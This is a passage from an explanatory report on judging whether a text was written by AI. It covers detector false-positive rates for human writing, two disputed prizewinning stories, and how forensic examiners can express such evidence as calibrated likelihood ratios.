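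The user is the easiest person to get the records from. A student accused of having an essay written by AI can show the teacher a saved conversation in which the model only corrected the spelling. The student gives up little privacy, because they decide what to reveal, but showing one conversation cannot prove that there were no others.

Without the user's consent, investigators generally need legal authority to search a device or obtain an account's contents. The EU's marking rules do not give them a general right to provider logs. Freshfields notes that an early draft of the code required internal logging where necessary, while the final version makes it optional. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* lets the EU's AI Office order a company to retain data, but only data needed to assess compliance with the AI Act. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of that law, so police investigating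 a blackmail letter would have to obtain the data some other way.

Courts can compel much wider retention. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until that September. Most of the users whose conversations it saved had nothing to do with the dispute.

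How much a search of provider records intrudes on users' privacy depends on what the police start with. If they have a suspect, they can ask for one account's records over a few days. If they have only an anonymous letter, the provider would have to search every user's conversations for it, and so would need to have kept them all, including questions about illness, debt or divorce that people would not have asked in public. A provider could store just a hash of each answer, which would confirm an exact copy without preserving readable text. But changing one comma would change the hash, and to find more heavily edited copies, the provider would have to keep more information about what people wrote.

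Checking for a mark can leave a record. Rijo reports that Google's portal deletes an uploaded file once it returns the result, but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. OpenAI says it does not store files submitted for checking unless the law requires it. An investigator with a confidential document may therefore prefer a detector that runs on their own computer. The EU code allows providers to offer this kind of detector instead of a website.

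## Human work mistaken for AI output

Researchers can calculate a keyed watermark's false positive rate in advance, but for accidental traces they have to run a detector on human writing and count its errors. Their counts range from none of 9,687 documents to every document in the sample.

### Resemblance without contact

A detector measures how much a text resembles AI output and has no record of how someone wrote it. Some people's writing has that resemblance, so a detector can misclassify their work.

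The simplest detectors measure how predictable the wording is. They run the text through a language model and average the log of the probability that the model gives to each token:

s = (1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Researchers often convert the average into perplexity, exp(−s). A perplexity of 20 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of draws from 20 equally likely tokens. Language models usually generate likely tokens, so their text tends to have low perplexity. The detector therefore flags any text below a threshold, but people who rely on common words and standard phrases also write low-perplexity text.

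Other detectors are classifiers, which can pick up irrelevant differences in texts, as they do in pictures. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on two standard collections, using 30 features such as vocabulary size and repeated phrases. Much of the human writing was fiction in one collection and came from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit in the other. The features that mattered most differed markedly between the two, and classifiers that did well on one kind of text did much worse on others. A detector trained mainly on novels could therefore flag an essay partly because it doesn't read like a novel.

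The DNA that put Lukis Anderson in jail really was Anderson's. But when a detector flags an essay that a student wrote alone, nothing has passed from a model to the essay, even through an intermediary, so the common phrases in it are not traces of a model. Models learned such phrases from human writing.

The comparison with Locard fails here because a feature that looks like a trace may not have come from contact, even if contact always leaves a trace. Kirk's claim that only the interpretation of physical evidence can err does not help the student either, because a detector's score is already an interpretation.

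### How rarely the best detectors flag human writing

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported that detectors flagged non-native writers' English as AI-generated more often than native speakers'. Non-native writers often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which lowers perplexity. The paper tested the detectors of its time, and the best current ones make far fewer errors, though people still cite it as evidence that detectors discriminate.

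Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 24 public collections of student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. They measured false positives on 9,687 English documents they trusted to be entirely human-written. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, flagged none. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, prompted only to say who had written the text, flagged one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about ten, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged about 200.

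A detector that never flagged anything would also have no false positives, so how often a detector misses AI text matters too. Pangram correctly classified 96.7 per cent of fully AI-written texts, and Gemini 4 Carbon 97.3 per cent. Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs is one of the study's authors.

Zero errors in a sample does not mean that the true rate is zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of human documents, the chance that it flags none of n independent documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

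(1 − p)⁹⁶⁸⁷ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 9,687 ≈ 0.03%

At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 31 of every 100,000 human documents. With one error in 9,687, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.05 per cent, so the test cannot show whether Pangram or Gemini 4 Carbon makes fewer mistakes.

The limit applies only to writing like that in the sample. Desai and colleagues excluded another 2,002 documents labelled human, including everything not in English, because they suspected machine translation or AI-written additions. Pangram's accuracy on all 11,689 documents labelled human was 99.9 per cent, which implies that it flagged about a dozen of the excluded ones. Those flags may have been correct, but the false positive rate in other languages is unknown.

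The collections include 657 essays by people learning English, and none of the reasons for exclusion seems to apply to them. If the sample included all 657, Pangram flagged none of them as AI-generated, which puts the upper limit on its false positive rate for such essays at about 0.45 per cent.

A detector might also do well by recognising old texts. Claude Opus 5.5 argued in nearly one in ten of its explanations for human texts that a date showed the text was older than language models. Desai and colleagues therefore replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's authorship verdicts changed, no more than changed between two runs of the same prompt.

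*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. About half the application cycles studied came before ChatGPT could have had much effect, because it was released on 30 November 2022, one day before that year's deadline. Any AI flag on essays from those cycles is almost certainly an error. The table gives the range over the three earlier years, for single essays and for applicants with at least one flagged essay.

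| What counts as AI | Essays flagged | Applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The error rate depends more on which labels count as AI use than on which company's detector is used. Counting Pangram's "mixed" label as AI use raises its false positive rate at least tenfold. The rate is higher for applicants than for essays because each applicant submits several essays, any of which could be flagged. If each applicant submitted five essays and each essay had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, about 13 per cent of applicants would have at least one flag, slightly more than the 11.9 per cent in the worst year.

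Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. Together with the results for essays by English learners, this suggests that the bias reported in 2023 is small or absent in the best current detectors, at least for English prose of a few hundred words. However, removing leftover essay questions, headers and formatting codes changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI.

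### How the detector and the text change the rate

Results for free, downloadable detectors are much less reassuring. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. Each had two versions, one from before a native speaker edited it and one from after. The company allowed editors to use AI tools only to catch mechanical errors. The table shows how often some of the detectors flagged manuscripts from 2018–2022.

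| Detector | Original | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Of the 13 detectors, six flagged more than 88 per cent of the original manuscripts and four flagged fewer than 1 per cent. The editing more than halved MAGE's false positives but raised those of Fast-DetectGPT by a quarter. The author and the content had stayed the same, so the detectors were responding to style.

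The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it does not show that these detectors treat non-native writers worse. A detector that flags every manuscript is useless for this kind of text, whoever wrote it. Park and colleagues used each detector as released, and a threshold chosen for other texts may be far too low or too high for academic prose.

Some detectors can recognize academic prose as human. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013–2015, and neither flagged any. Binoculars is free and flagged almost none of the manuscripts, so free detectors are not always worse.

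RoBERTa, a detector OpenAI released in 2019 to identify text from GPT-2, flagged 93.1 per cent of the manuscripts. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that what appears to be the same program, or a close relative, flagged only 1.7 per cent of 59,947 Reddit posts. The manuscripts' formal writing is one obvious difference, though a gap this large may also come from how each group set up the program.

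Chambers and Kelley tested whether detectors flag autistic people's writing more often, as some autistic writers had reported. One student whose professor had falsely accused her described her own writing as "formulaic". The researchers compared posts from 13 forums about autism with posts from 12 general forums. The detector flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from the autism forums and 1.5 per cent from the general ones. Posts in the autism forums were shorter, and the detector was more likely to flag shorter posts. But when the researchers cut every post to 300 words and left out shorter ones, the difference remained, at 1.7 against 1.2 per cent.

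That is an extra four or five flagged posts per thousand. Chambers and Kelley inferred autism from the forum a person posted in, and some of the recent posts may have been AI-generated. The result is a reason to test current detectors on autistic writers, but it is weak evidence of how Pangram or GPTZero would classify their writing.

Length matters because most detectors average a score over the tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more. A threshold that few long human texts cross will therefore catch more short ones by chance. Suppose that it gives a false positive rate of α at n₀ tokens, and that the average score of human text does not change with length. Janga and Zhan show that the rate at n tokens is then approximately

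α(n) = 1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

Here z is the value that a number drawn from the standard bell curve exceeds with probability α, and Φ(x) is the probability that the number falls below x. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts at 200 tokens would wrongly flag about 12 per cent at 50 tokens.

Janga and Zhan tested this on passages from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews, setting thresholds for a false-positive rate of 5 per cent at 200 tokens. At 10 tokens, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29.4 per cent of human passages, somewhat below the 36 per cent the formula predicts. The same detector flagged almost none of the manuscripts, whose median length was 950 words.

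A detector based on s, the average log-probability, did the opposite and flagged only 1.0 per cent of human passages at 10 tokens. A language model has little context at the start of a passage, so short human text looks less predictable and therefore less like AI. But short AI passages also look much less predictable, and this detector caught only 3.7 per cent of them even with a threshold set specially for 10 tokens.

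A separate threshold for each passage length kept the average false positive rate near 5 per cent, but the rate varied by type of text. At 50 tokens, the log-probability detector wrongly flagged 13.2 per cent of Wikipedia passages and 0.8 per cent of news passages. An average can therefore hide a much higher rate for one kind of writing or one group of writers.

### Recent texts of uncertain origin

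Writing from before ChatGPT is the safest test of false positives, because almost nobody could have used an AI to write it. But people may write differently now, and researchers rarely know who used an AI for recent texts.

Karr and colleagues also tested 336 abstracts published in 2023–2025. Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent and GPTZero 8.9 per cent. The team does not count these flags as confirmed errors, because the researchers who wrote the abstracts may have used AI. The rates varied widely by subject. Pangram flagged 2.1 per cent of recent abstracts in chemistry and 26.6 per cent in theology.

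Real AI use is probably the main reason for the increase. The same detectors, at the same threshold, flagged none of the 306 older abstracts, which puts their false positive rate at no more than about 1 per cent. They also flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which puts the limit for that subject at about 4 per cent. A long-standing habit of theological prose therefore cannot explain a rate of 26.6 per cent.

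Researchers may also have picked up phrases from the AI text they read, which would be secondary transfer through a person. A detector that flagged such an abstract would be wrong about who wrote it, although part of the style would have come from a model. We cannot tell from the detector's score which of these happened with any single recent abstract.

Desai and colleagues had the same difficulty with 1,000 news articles published after the release of all the models they tested. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5 per cent of the 812 that Pangram labelled human, or about four articles, and other frontier models flagged up to 5 per cent. Desai and colleagues note that newer AI models may have written some of these articles. The test also uses Pangram's labels to identify the human articles, so it cannot reveal Pangram's errors.

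### Text with more than one author

A text can also combine human and AI work. A student may write a draft and ask a model to improve it, or take a plot from a model and write the story alone. Desai and colleagues handle such cases by asking who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. They count a text's claims, events and organisation as ideas.

The table shows how often two detectors were correct in each of the four cases. The first row includes the human documents that Desai and colleagues left out when they measured false positives.

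| Ideas from | Prose from | Documents | Pangram 4.1, prose | Gemini 4 Carbon, prose | Gemini 4 Carbon, ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 11,689 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| AI | Person | 50 | 96.0% | 100.0% | 62.0% |
| AI | AI | 16,149 | 96.7% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| Person | AI | 8,539 | Not scored | 81.3% | 98.0% |

In the last row, Gemini 4 Carbon usually detected that an AI had worked on the prose and nearly always attributed the ideas to a person. It did worse when a person had written up an AI's ideas, though 50 documents are too few for a precise figure. An examiner could therefore sometimes report that the ideas were probably the writer's own and that a model had probably reworded the text, which is much fairer than reporting that AI wrote it.

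Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on the last row because they and Pangram define AI editing differently. They counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, however little the model changed. In the lightest edits in one collection, the model changed a median of 2 per cent of the words, or about 20 words in a 1,000-word essay. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. A lightly edited essay that Pangram correctly labelled human by its own definition would therefore have counted as an error under theirs.

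Karr and colleagues' results show why the definition matters. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to refine each abstract. In the older group, Pangram had flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64 per cent of the refined versions, and GPTZero flagged 38 per cent. For refined versions of recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 80 per cent and GPTZero 49 per cent. Karr and colleagues call this light editing and treat it as a stand-in for help that many guidelines permit. But they asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, and did not limit it to correcting grammar.

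These flags correctly indicate that a model chose some of the words, because the refined abstracts carry a trace of it, but a university would be wrong to read them as proof that the student did not do the work. The detector's score is the same under either reading, so whether a flag counts as an error depends on the university's rule. A rule that allows AI for "polishing" is hard to enforce with a detector that mostly measures AI polishing.

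It is unclear how much of the effect comes from polish in general. The Wordvice manuscripts show that a human editor can change a detector's result, but Park and colleagues did not test Pangram or GPTZero. If those detectors also flagged text that a human editor had improved, some students who had never used an AI would also be at risk.

In the admissions essays, "mixed" was the least reliable label for both detectors. Marking individual sentences has a similar weakness. Pudasaini and colleagues cite figures from Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, that put false positives at under 1 per cent for whole documents and under 4 per cent for sentences. At 4 per cent, a detector would wrongly mark an average of two sentences in a 50-sentence essay written entirely by a human, and a reader could easily conclude that an AI had written those two.

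Karr and colleagues put their AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a program that alters text to escape detection. Pangram and GPTZero then flagged 4 per cent or fewer of them. A student who only has a model improve a paragraph is therefore more likely to be accused than one who has a model write the whole essay and then disguises it.

### Two prizewinning stories

In May 2026, a dispute arose over whether AI had been used to write "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize published in the literary magazine Granta. Readers on social media pointed to features of its style that they associated with AI and shared results from detectors. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that the detector Pangram was run on all the winning stories since 2012 and indicated at least some AI use in Nazir's story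 and in stories by two other writers. The stories' authors had not given express permission for the test.

Granta asked Claude whether the story was AI-generated. In the magazine's statement, publisher Sigrid Rausing (2026) quotes Claude's conclusion that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". But Claude also mentioned a few passages that did not fit the pattern. NDTV reports that it raised the possibility that someone had used AI to elaborate a human-written core. Rausing said the judges might have rewarded AI plagiarism but that "perhaps we never will know", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

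The Commonwealth Foundation, which awards the prize, looked for evidence outside the text. It examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). It concluded that the writers had not used AI, and on 1 July it named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries. By then, Granta had ended its partnership with the prize.

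Many people mocked Granta for asking a chatbot. Desai and colleagues open their study with the case and argue that the magazine was only a few months early. Their point about the method is fair, since frontier models have improved quickly. On one sample of documents, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, judged the prose correctly 75 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, 94 per cent. How reliable Claude's answer was in May depends on which version Granta used. Even the best score on a set of documents would not have shown that the answer about this story was right.

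Claude's answer also added less to Pangram's result than it may have seemed to, because both judged the same words. Desai and colleagues found that different detectors largely cite the same evidence and interpret it the same way, so a natural style that resembles AI writing could mislead several of them at once. Dated drafts are separate evidence.

A similar case followed in October, when the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that The Atlantic had run the winning story through the detector Pangram, which indicated that AI had generated all of it except an excerpt from another author's poem. The prize's organisers interviewed Kundizeza, analysed the drafts' metadata, and let the award stand.

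If both reviews were right, Pangram made two conspicuous errors within months. At a false positive rate of 0.03 per cent, it would flag only about one human-written story in 3,200. People may have tested thousands of stories and publicised only those it flagged. The rate may also be higher for literary fiction from the Caribbean and Africa than for the texts in Desai and colleagues' collections. In Nazir's case, the detector was probably an older version than the one they tested.

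NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that every author accused in the year's prize scandals was nonwhite. This pattern could come from the detectors or from the people who decide whose work to test. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Twice as many Black teenagers said so as white or Latino teenagers.

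Human judgment is not a safe replacement for software. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. The officers' AUROC was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Of the essays they thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had classified about a third as human. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after Isley and colleagues controlled for the essays' measured quality.

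The Caine Prize will now require AI declarations from publishers who submit stories and from all shortlisted writers. A declaration records what a writer says about AI use, but it cannot show how the story developed. Nazir and Kundizeza could answer the accusations because they had kept their drafts, but a writer who overwrites a single file may have no similar evidence.

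## From a match to a statement about origin

After Pangram flagged Simbarashe Kundizeza's story, the organisers of the Caine Prize still had to decide whether to withdraw the award. Such a decision depends on everything people know about a text, and a detector's result is only part of that. An examiner who reports the result has to state how strongly it supports one account of the text's origin over another. The wording must allow for drafts, interviews and other evidence the examiner may never see.

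### What a flag means among 10,000 essays

Suppose a university runs a detector on 10,000 essays. AI wrote 5 per cent of them, or 500, and the detector catches 97 per cent of those, or 485. The probability that AI wrote a flagged essay depends on how many of the 9,500 human essays the detector flags by mistake.

| False positive rate | Human essays flagged | All essays flagged | Flagged essays that AI wrote | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
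|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 1 | 486 | 99.8% | 9,700 |
| 1% | 95 | 580 | 84% | 97 |
| 10% | 950 | 1,435 | 34% | 9.7 |

The best commercial detectors are probably near the top row for ordinary English essays, while several free ones do worse than the bottom row.

The detector's false positive rate is 1 per cent. This is the probability that it flags an essay a student wrote, whereas the probability that a student wrote a flagged essay is about 16 per cent. Confusing the two is known as the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy.

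Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The odds after the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. Before the test, the odds that AI wrote a given essay are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 97 raises them to 97 to 19, or about 5 to 1, which is equivalent to the 84 per cent probability in the table.

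With a likelihood ratio of 97 in both cases, 99 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct if AI had written half the essays, but only 33 per cent would be if it had written one in 200.

### Who supplies the prior odds

An examiner can measure the likelihood ratio on texts of known origin, but the prior odds depend on matters outside the examiner's expertise, such as how the student usually writes and whether anyone saw them working. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) leaves those odds to the judge or jury, and holds that experts go beyond their role if they directly assert who wrote a disputed text.

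The Forensic Science Regulator, who sets forensic standards for England and Wales, takes the same position. The Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) offers experts a standard paragraph for their reports. It explains that the level of support reflects how much more probable the observations would be under one account than under another, and that "it does not logically follow" that this account is more likely to be true.

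A teacher who receives a ratio of 97 may not know what to do with it, and researchers have not settled how best to present such ratios to people without statistical training. One solution is to show the result for several levels of prior suspicion without choosing among them. A ratio of 97 raises a 1 per cent suspicion to 49 per cent, a 5 per cent suspicion to 84 per cent and a 50 per cent suspicion to 99 per cent. The teacher can then see that the flag alone would not justify punishing a student whom nobody had reason to suspect.

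### A text labelled "Claude"

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, so changing the alternative can change the ratio enormously. For example, the detector Claude Fable 5.2 might label an anonymous article "Claude". The table gives the chance of that label for several possible writers. The figures for AI models come from Desai and colleagues' tests. The figure for people is an assumption based on the results of a related detector, Claude Opus 5.5, which mistook roughly ten of 9,687 human documents for AI.

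| Actual writer | Chance of the label "Claude" | Likelihood ratio, Claude against this writer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 99% | – |
| Kimi K3 | At least 89% | At most 1.1 |
| Models from the eight smaller labs, on average | 18% | 5.5 |
| A person without AI | 0.1% (assumed) | 990 |

The label is strong evidence that Claude wrote the article if the only alternative is a person, but very weak evidence if the alternative is Kimi K3.

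The next table starts from two invented sets of prior probabilities and uses 89 per cent for Kimi K3.

| Actual writer | Case A, before | Case A, after | Case B, before | Case B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Claude | 8% | 81% | 2% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 2% | 18% | 8% | 77% |

In both cases the label nearly rules out a human writer but barely changes the odds between the two models. In case A, Claude was four times as probable as Kimi K3 before the test and is about 4.4 times as probable after it. In case B, which might describe a website whose staff mostly use Kimi, an article labelled "Claude" is more than three times as likely to come from Kimi K3 as from Claude.

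Comparing "Claude wrote it" with "Claude did not write it" does not avoid the problem, because the second account is a mixture of possible sources, and the probability of a match under it depends on what the mixture contains. The ratio would be about 49 in case A and 13 in case B, compared with 990 if the examiner left Kimi K3 out. Each new model with Claude-like habits can lower the ratio further.

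The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) warns against choosing an alternative because it gives a large likelihood ratio. Its example is the claim that the suspect "has nothing to do with it", which may make the evidence look as strong as possible. For AI text, the alternative "a person wrote it unaided" can have the same effect when the dispute is about which model somebody used.

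To separate Claude from Kimi K3, the examiner would need a test built for that purpose, with reference samples from both. Running the same detector again would not help. If the new test identified the right model 90 per cent of the time for each, a result of "Claude" would have a likelihood ratio of 9.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Many programs also give a confidence score, such as "95 per cent Claude". This score is generally neither the probability that Claude wrote the text nor a measure of the strength of the evidence, though readers may take it for the first and examiners may be tempted to use it as the second.

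A classifier's score depends on the mixture of texts in its training set. If a classifier has only two answers, Claude and human, and its scores are accurate for the mixture it learned from, a score of 95 per cent for Claude means odds of 19 to 1. If half the training texts were by Claude, the prior odds were even, so the likelihood ratio is 19. If nine-tenths were by Claude, the prior odds were 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2.

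The scores may also be too high or too low. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) compares the problem to weather forecasting. If it rains on only 60 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance, the forecasts overstate the risk, but they may still rank the days correctly by their chance of rain. An authorship program can likewise rank texts correctly even when the size of its scores means little.

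The usual remedy is calibration. Barlow and colleagues describe it for deciding whether one person wrote two texts, but an examiner could use the same steps to attribute a text to a model:

1. Collect texts of known origin that resemble the questioned one, some from the suspected source and some from the alternative.
2. Run the program on all of them and record each score, x.
3. Use logistic regression to find the values of α and β in the equation log LR = α + βx that best separate the two groups. Give the groups equal weight, so that their sizes do not affect the result.
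4. Put the questioned text's score into the equation.

For example, a confidence of 99.9 per cent corresponds to log-odds of 6.9. If the program is overconfident, the examiner might find that α is −0.5 and β is 0.4. The log of the likelihood ratio is then about 2.3, so the ratio is about 10, which is moderate evidence rather than the near certainty that 99.9 per cent suggests.

Calibration also uses the score itself, not just whether it crossed the threshold. The ratio of 97 in the essay example is an average over every essay above the threshold, and an essay that only just crosses it is usually weaker evidence than that average suggests.

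The examiner then needs a separate set of texts to check the calibrated ratios. The standard measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for texts from the suspected source + average of log₂(1 + LR) for the others]

Lower costs are better, and a program that always gave a ratio of 1 would have a cost of exactly 1. If the suspected source did write a text, a ratio of 100 adds a cost of only 0.01, while a ratio of 1/100 adds 6.7. A few confident mistakes can therefore outweigh many correct answers. Plain accuracy, which Modarres et al. and Ko et al. report for attributing text to models, gives every mistake the same weight.

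Ghatpande and colleagues tested calibrated ratios on 4,574 Japanese blog posts by 2,287 people, cutting each post to about 1,000 characters. Their best system was clearly informative, with a cost of 0.32, but Barlow and colleagues point out that nobody has established what counts as a good value.

Finding suitable calibration texts is the hardest part. They should match the questioned text in genre, length and other conditions, but there is no agreed standard for how closely, so opposing experts can dispute the choice. Barlow and colleagues tried to avoid the need for these texts by correcting one program's scores directly for length and repetition. Across 15 collections, the better of their two corrections beat ordinary calibration in about 45 per cent of tests. This result is encouraging, but the tests covered only human authors and a single program.

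An examiner can usually generate as many reference samples from an AI model as they like. Samples from people are harder to get, especially for something like a blackmail letter. But Ko and colleagues' results on later model versions suggest that likelihood ratios calibrated on last year's Claude would overstate the evidence about this year's.

The number of test texts also limits how large a ratio an examiner can defend. Pangram's observed false positive rate of zero would make a flag infinitely strong evidence, but the upper limit of 0.03 per cent supports a ratio of only about 3,100.

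### Combining a watermark, a style match and a log entry

Ghatpande and colleagues explain that an examiner may multiply likelihood ratios when the pieces of evidence are independent. They must be independent under each account of the text's origin. For instance, if a person wrote the essay, one test wrongly flagging it must not make the other test more likely to do so.

Two style detectors rarely make independent errors, because they analyse the same words. If each catches 97 per cent of AI essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives about 9,400. But if the second detector also flags half of the human essays that the first wrongly flags, both flag 0.5 per cent of human essays, and the correct ratio is only about 190.

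If the examiner has enough texts of known origin, logistic regression can allow for the overlap. It gives each detector's score its own weight:

log LR = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Ghatpande and colleagues combined systems in this way, using features such as function words and commas alongside embeddings from language models. The combination strengthened ratios that pointed to the right answer and weakened those that pointed to the wrong one.

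A keyed watermark and a style match are much closer to independent when the alternative is an unaided human writer, because a person who writes like Claude is no more likely to match a random key by chance. If the detector finds the mark in 60 per cent of Claude's texts and wrongly finds it in 1 per cent of unmarked ones, its likelihood ratio is 60. Multiplying that by the assumed ratio of 990 for the style label gives a combined ratio of about 59,000. Heavy editing could weaken both signals together in Claude's texts, but with these figures that dependence changes the result by only about 1 per cent.

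The watermark also helps distinguish Claude from Kimi K3 when style does not. Detecting a watermark raises the ratio in Claude's favour from 1.1 to about 67. If the detector finds no watermark, the combined evidence favours Kimi K3 by about 2 to 1, provided that Claude would have marked the text and nobody has rewritten it.

But Kimi K3 might have learned both Claude's style and a faint trace of its watermark from the same training texts. The two results would then have a common cause, so the examiner could not simply multiply their ratios. If the detector found the watermark in 20 per cent of Kimi K3's texts, the watermark's ratio would fall from 60 to 3, even before allowing for any overlap with style.

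If Anthropic's records contain a 300-word letter as one of Claude's answers, a style match adds almost nothing, because the log entry already explains the style. The examiner should check whether the letter appears in the answer or only in the prompt, since a teacher who pasted an essay into Claude to ask whether AI had written it would also leave a word-for-word copy in the log. If a person wrote the letter and asked Claude to translate it, the log, the watermark and the style would all point to Claude because they come from the same request.

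Logs and watermarks are not independent evidence if the dispute is about the provider's honesty, because the same company controls both the logs and the watermark key. An examiner who has seen the log may also be more likely to find the expected style. When results are already known, ENFSI suggests having another practitioner do the assessment without seeing them.

### Four statements about origin

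The evidence an examiner needs depends on how much the statement claims.

| Statement | Accounts to compare it with | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI was used | A person wrote the text unaided | A detector with a measured false positive rate on similar human writing, or a keyed watermark |
| A model of this family wrote it | Another family wrote it, perhaps one trained on this family's output | Error rates for each plausible rival, or a watermark that only this family carries |
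| This exact model wrote it | A neighbouring version or a fine-tuned copy wrote it | A log entry or signed record naming the version, or a style test shown to separate close relatives |
| This person gave the prompt | Someone else with access gave it | Account and device records, together with evidence of who was using them |

The second statement implies the first, and the third implies the second, so the probability cannot rise from one statement to the next. In case A, the probability that an AI wrote the article is about 99 per cent, and the probability that Claude did is 81 per cent. If four versions of Claude were equally plausible, the probability for each would be about 20 per cent.

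The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes similar levels in ordinary casework. Source-level questions concern where a trace came from, and activity-level questions concern what somebody did. The first three statements are about the source, and the last is about an activity. There are also offence-level questions, such as whether a student acted dishonestly. The Regulator reserves findings of guilt for the court and warns experts that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers".

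ENFSI gives an example in which investigators find a woman's DNA on the hands of a suspect in an alleged assault. The suspect agrees that the DNA is hers but says it came from innocent social contact. A likelihood ratio for whose DNA it is would then be irrelevant, however large, and a court could mistake it for support for the assault allegation. ENFSI does not accept a lack of data about how DNA moves as a reason for examiners to fall back on the easier question of whose DNA it is.

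The same can happen with an essay. If a student admits that Claude corrected the grammar, a ratio of 990 for "Claude rather than an unaided person" does not show whether the student asked for corrections or for an essay. The best evidence of that is probably the saved conversation and the drafts.

### What forensic bodies expect

ENFSI asks that evaluative reports, which weigh findings for a court, be balanced, logical, robust and transparent. A balanced report considers at least two competing accounts. A logical one gives the probability of the findings under each account, not the probability of each account given the findings. A robust report can withstand cross-examination, and a transparent one shows how the examiner reached the conclusion. If nobody can formulate an alternative account, the examiner should state that they are not assessing the value of the findings.

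Under the guideline, examiners should also estimate the likelihood ratios of possible results before examining anything, at least when the issue is what somebody did. This would also be useful in a dispute over whether the source is Claude or Kimi K3. An examiner could see that the label "Claude" would have a ratio of at most 1.1, and tell the client that the test was not worth running.

Examiners may report the ratio as a number or in words, but they must work out the ratio first and then choose words to fit it. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) gives "much more probable" as an example of such wording. The institute has worked this way since 2010, and the guideline is meant for nearly sixty laboratories across Europe.

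The international standard *Forensic sciences* (ISO, 2025) now sets requirements for interpretation in every forensic discipline. It applies to opinions based on human judgement and to those based on a statistical model. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) recommends using methods calibrated and validated under casework conditions. A detector validated on unedited 1,000-word news stories does not meet that recommendation when applied to a short, edited email.

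ENFSI lets examiners rely on experience where data are insufficient, provided they can explain the grounds for their opinion. Relying on experience is harder to justify for AI output than for glass or shoe prints. An examiner's experience of a model may be out of date within months, and examiners seldom learn whether their past answers were right.

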